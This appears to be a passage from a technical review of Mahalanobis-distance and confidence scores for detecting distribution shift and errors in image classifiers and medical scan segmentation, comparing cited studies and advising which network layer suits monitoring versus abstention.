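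| Score | EVA | CLIP | Reviews with covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 5.4% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Gap between the two highest class scores | 4.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 5.6% | 11.3% | 22.2% |
| Δ-MDS | 4.2% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Δ-MDS plus the gap | 3.9% | 5.1% | 13.9% |

The plain Mahalanobis score was the worst of these five in every column. Δ-MDS did much better with features from the same depth, so those features contain information about errors. Heng and Soh used only late features, and nobody appears to have tried the same difference at an early layer. Δ-MDS needs enough misclassified training images to fit the second group, and a network that has memorised its training set misclassifies too few.

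Distance can still be useful for abstention. On a test set that includes sketches of the ImageNet classes, the plain Mahalanobis score with EVA had a lower AURC than softmax probability (7.3% against 8.2%). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar trend when comparing penultimate-layer scores. Simple probability scores were best at catching misclassified ID images, but several scores based on feature geometry became more competitive on convolutional networks as the shift grew.

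Adding a distance can also make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) combined softmax confidence and entropy with the distance to the predicted class's mean, using a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Including the distance lowered AUROC for finding errors from 92.4% to 88.1%. With thresholds chosen to guarantee an error rate below 5%, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of test images, compared with 80.6% for the three-part score. The study covers one network, unshifted images and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, so it is weak evidence about new scanners. It still suggests that a distance should improve error detection on labelled data before it affects ordinary cases.

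### Hospitals that differ in difficulty

Scans from two hospitals can both differ from the training data even though the model should abstain on only one set. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tested a network that outlines the prostate in MRI scans. Its average Dice score was 92.8 out of 100 at the training hospital, which used a coil on the body surface. At two hospitals that used an internal coil, the averages were 89.0 and 18.0. A detector that responds to the coil would reject scans from both, even though the network performed well at the first.

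Joham and colleagues scored the scans with a Mahalanobis distance on features from DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, and measured how far the AURC exceeded that of a perfect ranking. Within individual hospitals, the excess was 7.3 points with features of the whole image, 4.0 with features averaged over only the patches that overlapped the predicted outline, and 3.0 when they also drew the outline onto the image. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 86 scans. Joham and colleagues attribute the weak whole-image result to features that capture how a hospital's scans look, whether or not the outline is right.

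They also warn against ranking all hospitals' scans together, as earlier work did, because a score can then do well by placing easy hospitals ahead of hard ones, even if it can't find the bad outlines within any one hospital. This matters especially for early layers. If a layer responds mainly to the scanner, all scans from one machine get similar scores, and the score can't be used to choose which of them to refuse.

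In *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) measured the expected performance drop on the same CT and MRI scans they had used to test intensity histograms. They set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID scans. A shifted scan that the detector accepts counts as $S_0-S(x)$, where $S_0$ is the average Dice score on ID scans and $S(x)$ is the Dice score on that scan. A rejected scan counts as zero.

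For the new MRI scanner, the drop was only 0.03 without any detector, so the histogram could not reduce it much. For the new CT scanners, the histogram reduced the drop from 0.32 to 0.27, with an AUROC of 73%. MOOD-1, the network trained to find artificial defects, could barely tell the new CT scanners from the old ones (its AUROC was 51%), but it reduced the drop to 0.23, the largest reduction of any detector. It evidently rejected scans that the segmentation network handled badly.

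The measure is also flawed because it doesn't penalize refusing a shifted scan. A detector that rejects every scan from a new hospital gets a drop of zero, even if the network would have outlined nearly all of them well. A risk-coverage curve shows these rejections as lost coverage.

### Matching the layer to the purpose

Early and middle layers are a good choice for monitoring incoming data. Their sensitivity to harmless changes is less of a problem there, because an alarm can prompt a check of the scanner instead of a refusal. Monitoring can also average scores over many scans. Suppose a new machine raises a layer's score by a quarter of a standard deviation. The AUROC for single scans is only 57%, but the average of 100 independent scans has a standard deviation one tenth as large, so the same rise is 2.5 standard deviations of the average. Because rotations and other changes in arrangement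 may appear only at later layers, a monitor should track several depths separately.

Staff can then check the classifier on a labelled sample. With 200 scans and an accuracy of 88%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. If that accuracy is acceptable, they can add scans from the new machine to the detector's reference data. For example, if the machine shifts one feature by three standard deviations, a scan at the new machine's mean has a squared distance of 9. Refitting on equal numbers of old and new scans moves the reference mean halfway and raises the variance from 1 to 3.25. The same scan then has a squared distance of 1.5²/3.25, or about 0.7. The detector stops flagging the approved machine, but it also becomes less sensitive to other changes in that feature.

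If the goal of abstaining is to avoid errors, the classifier's confidence is a better starting point than a Mahalanobis score from any layer. An inner layer's distance is worth adding if labelled examples show that errors become more common as it grows, or if nobody wants the artefact to influence a diagnosis. This distance can have its own threshold, so that ordinary cases still depend on confidence. The response can also be gradual, as when Ziomek and colleagues use the distance to shift a prediction towards a cautious fallback instead of withholding it.

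Rejecting unknown classes requires late features, usually without the early ones. An early layer also flags familiar classes in unfamiliar lighting. Full-spectrum evaluation rightly counts these flags as mistakes for this purpose, so test data should include such images. Confidence is a weaker substitute for Mahalanobis distance here than it is for catching ordinary errors, because the classifier has no correct answer to give and may still be confident in a wrong one.
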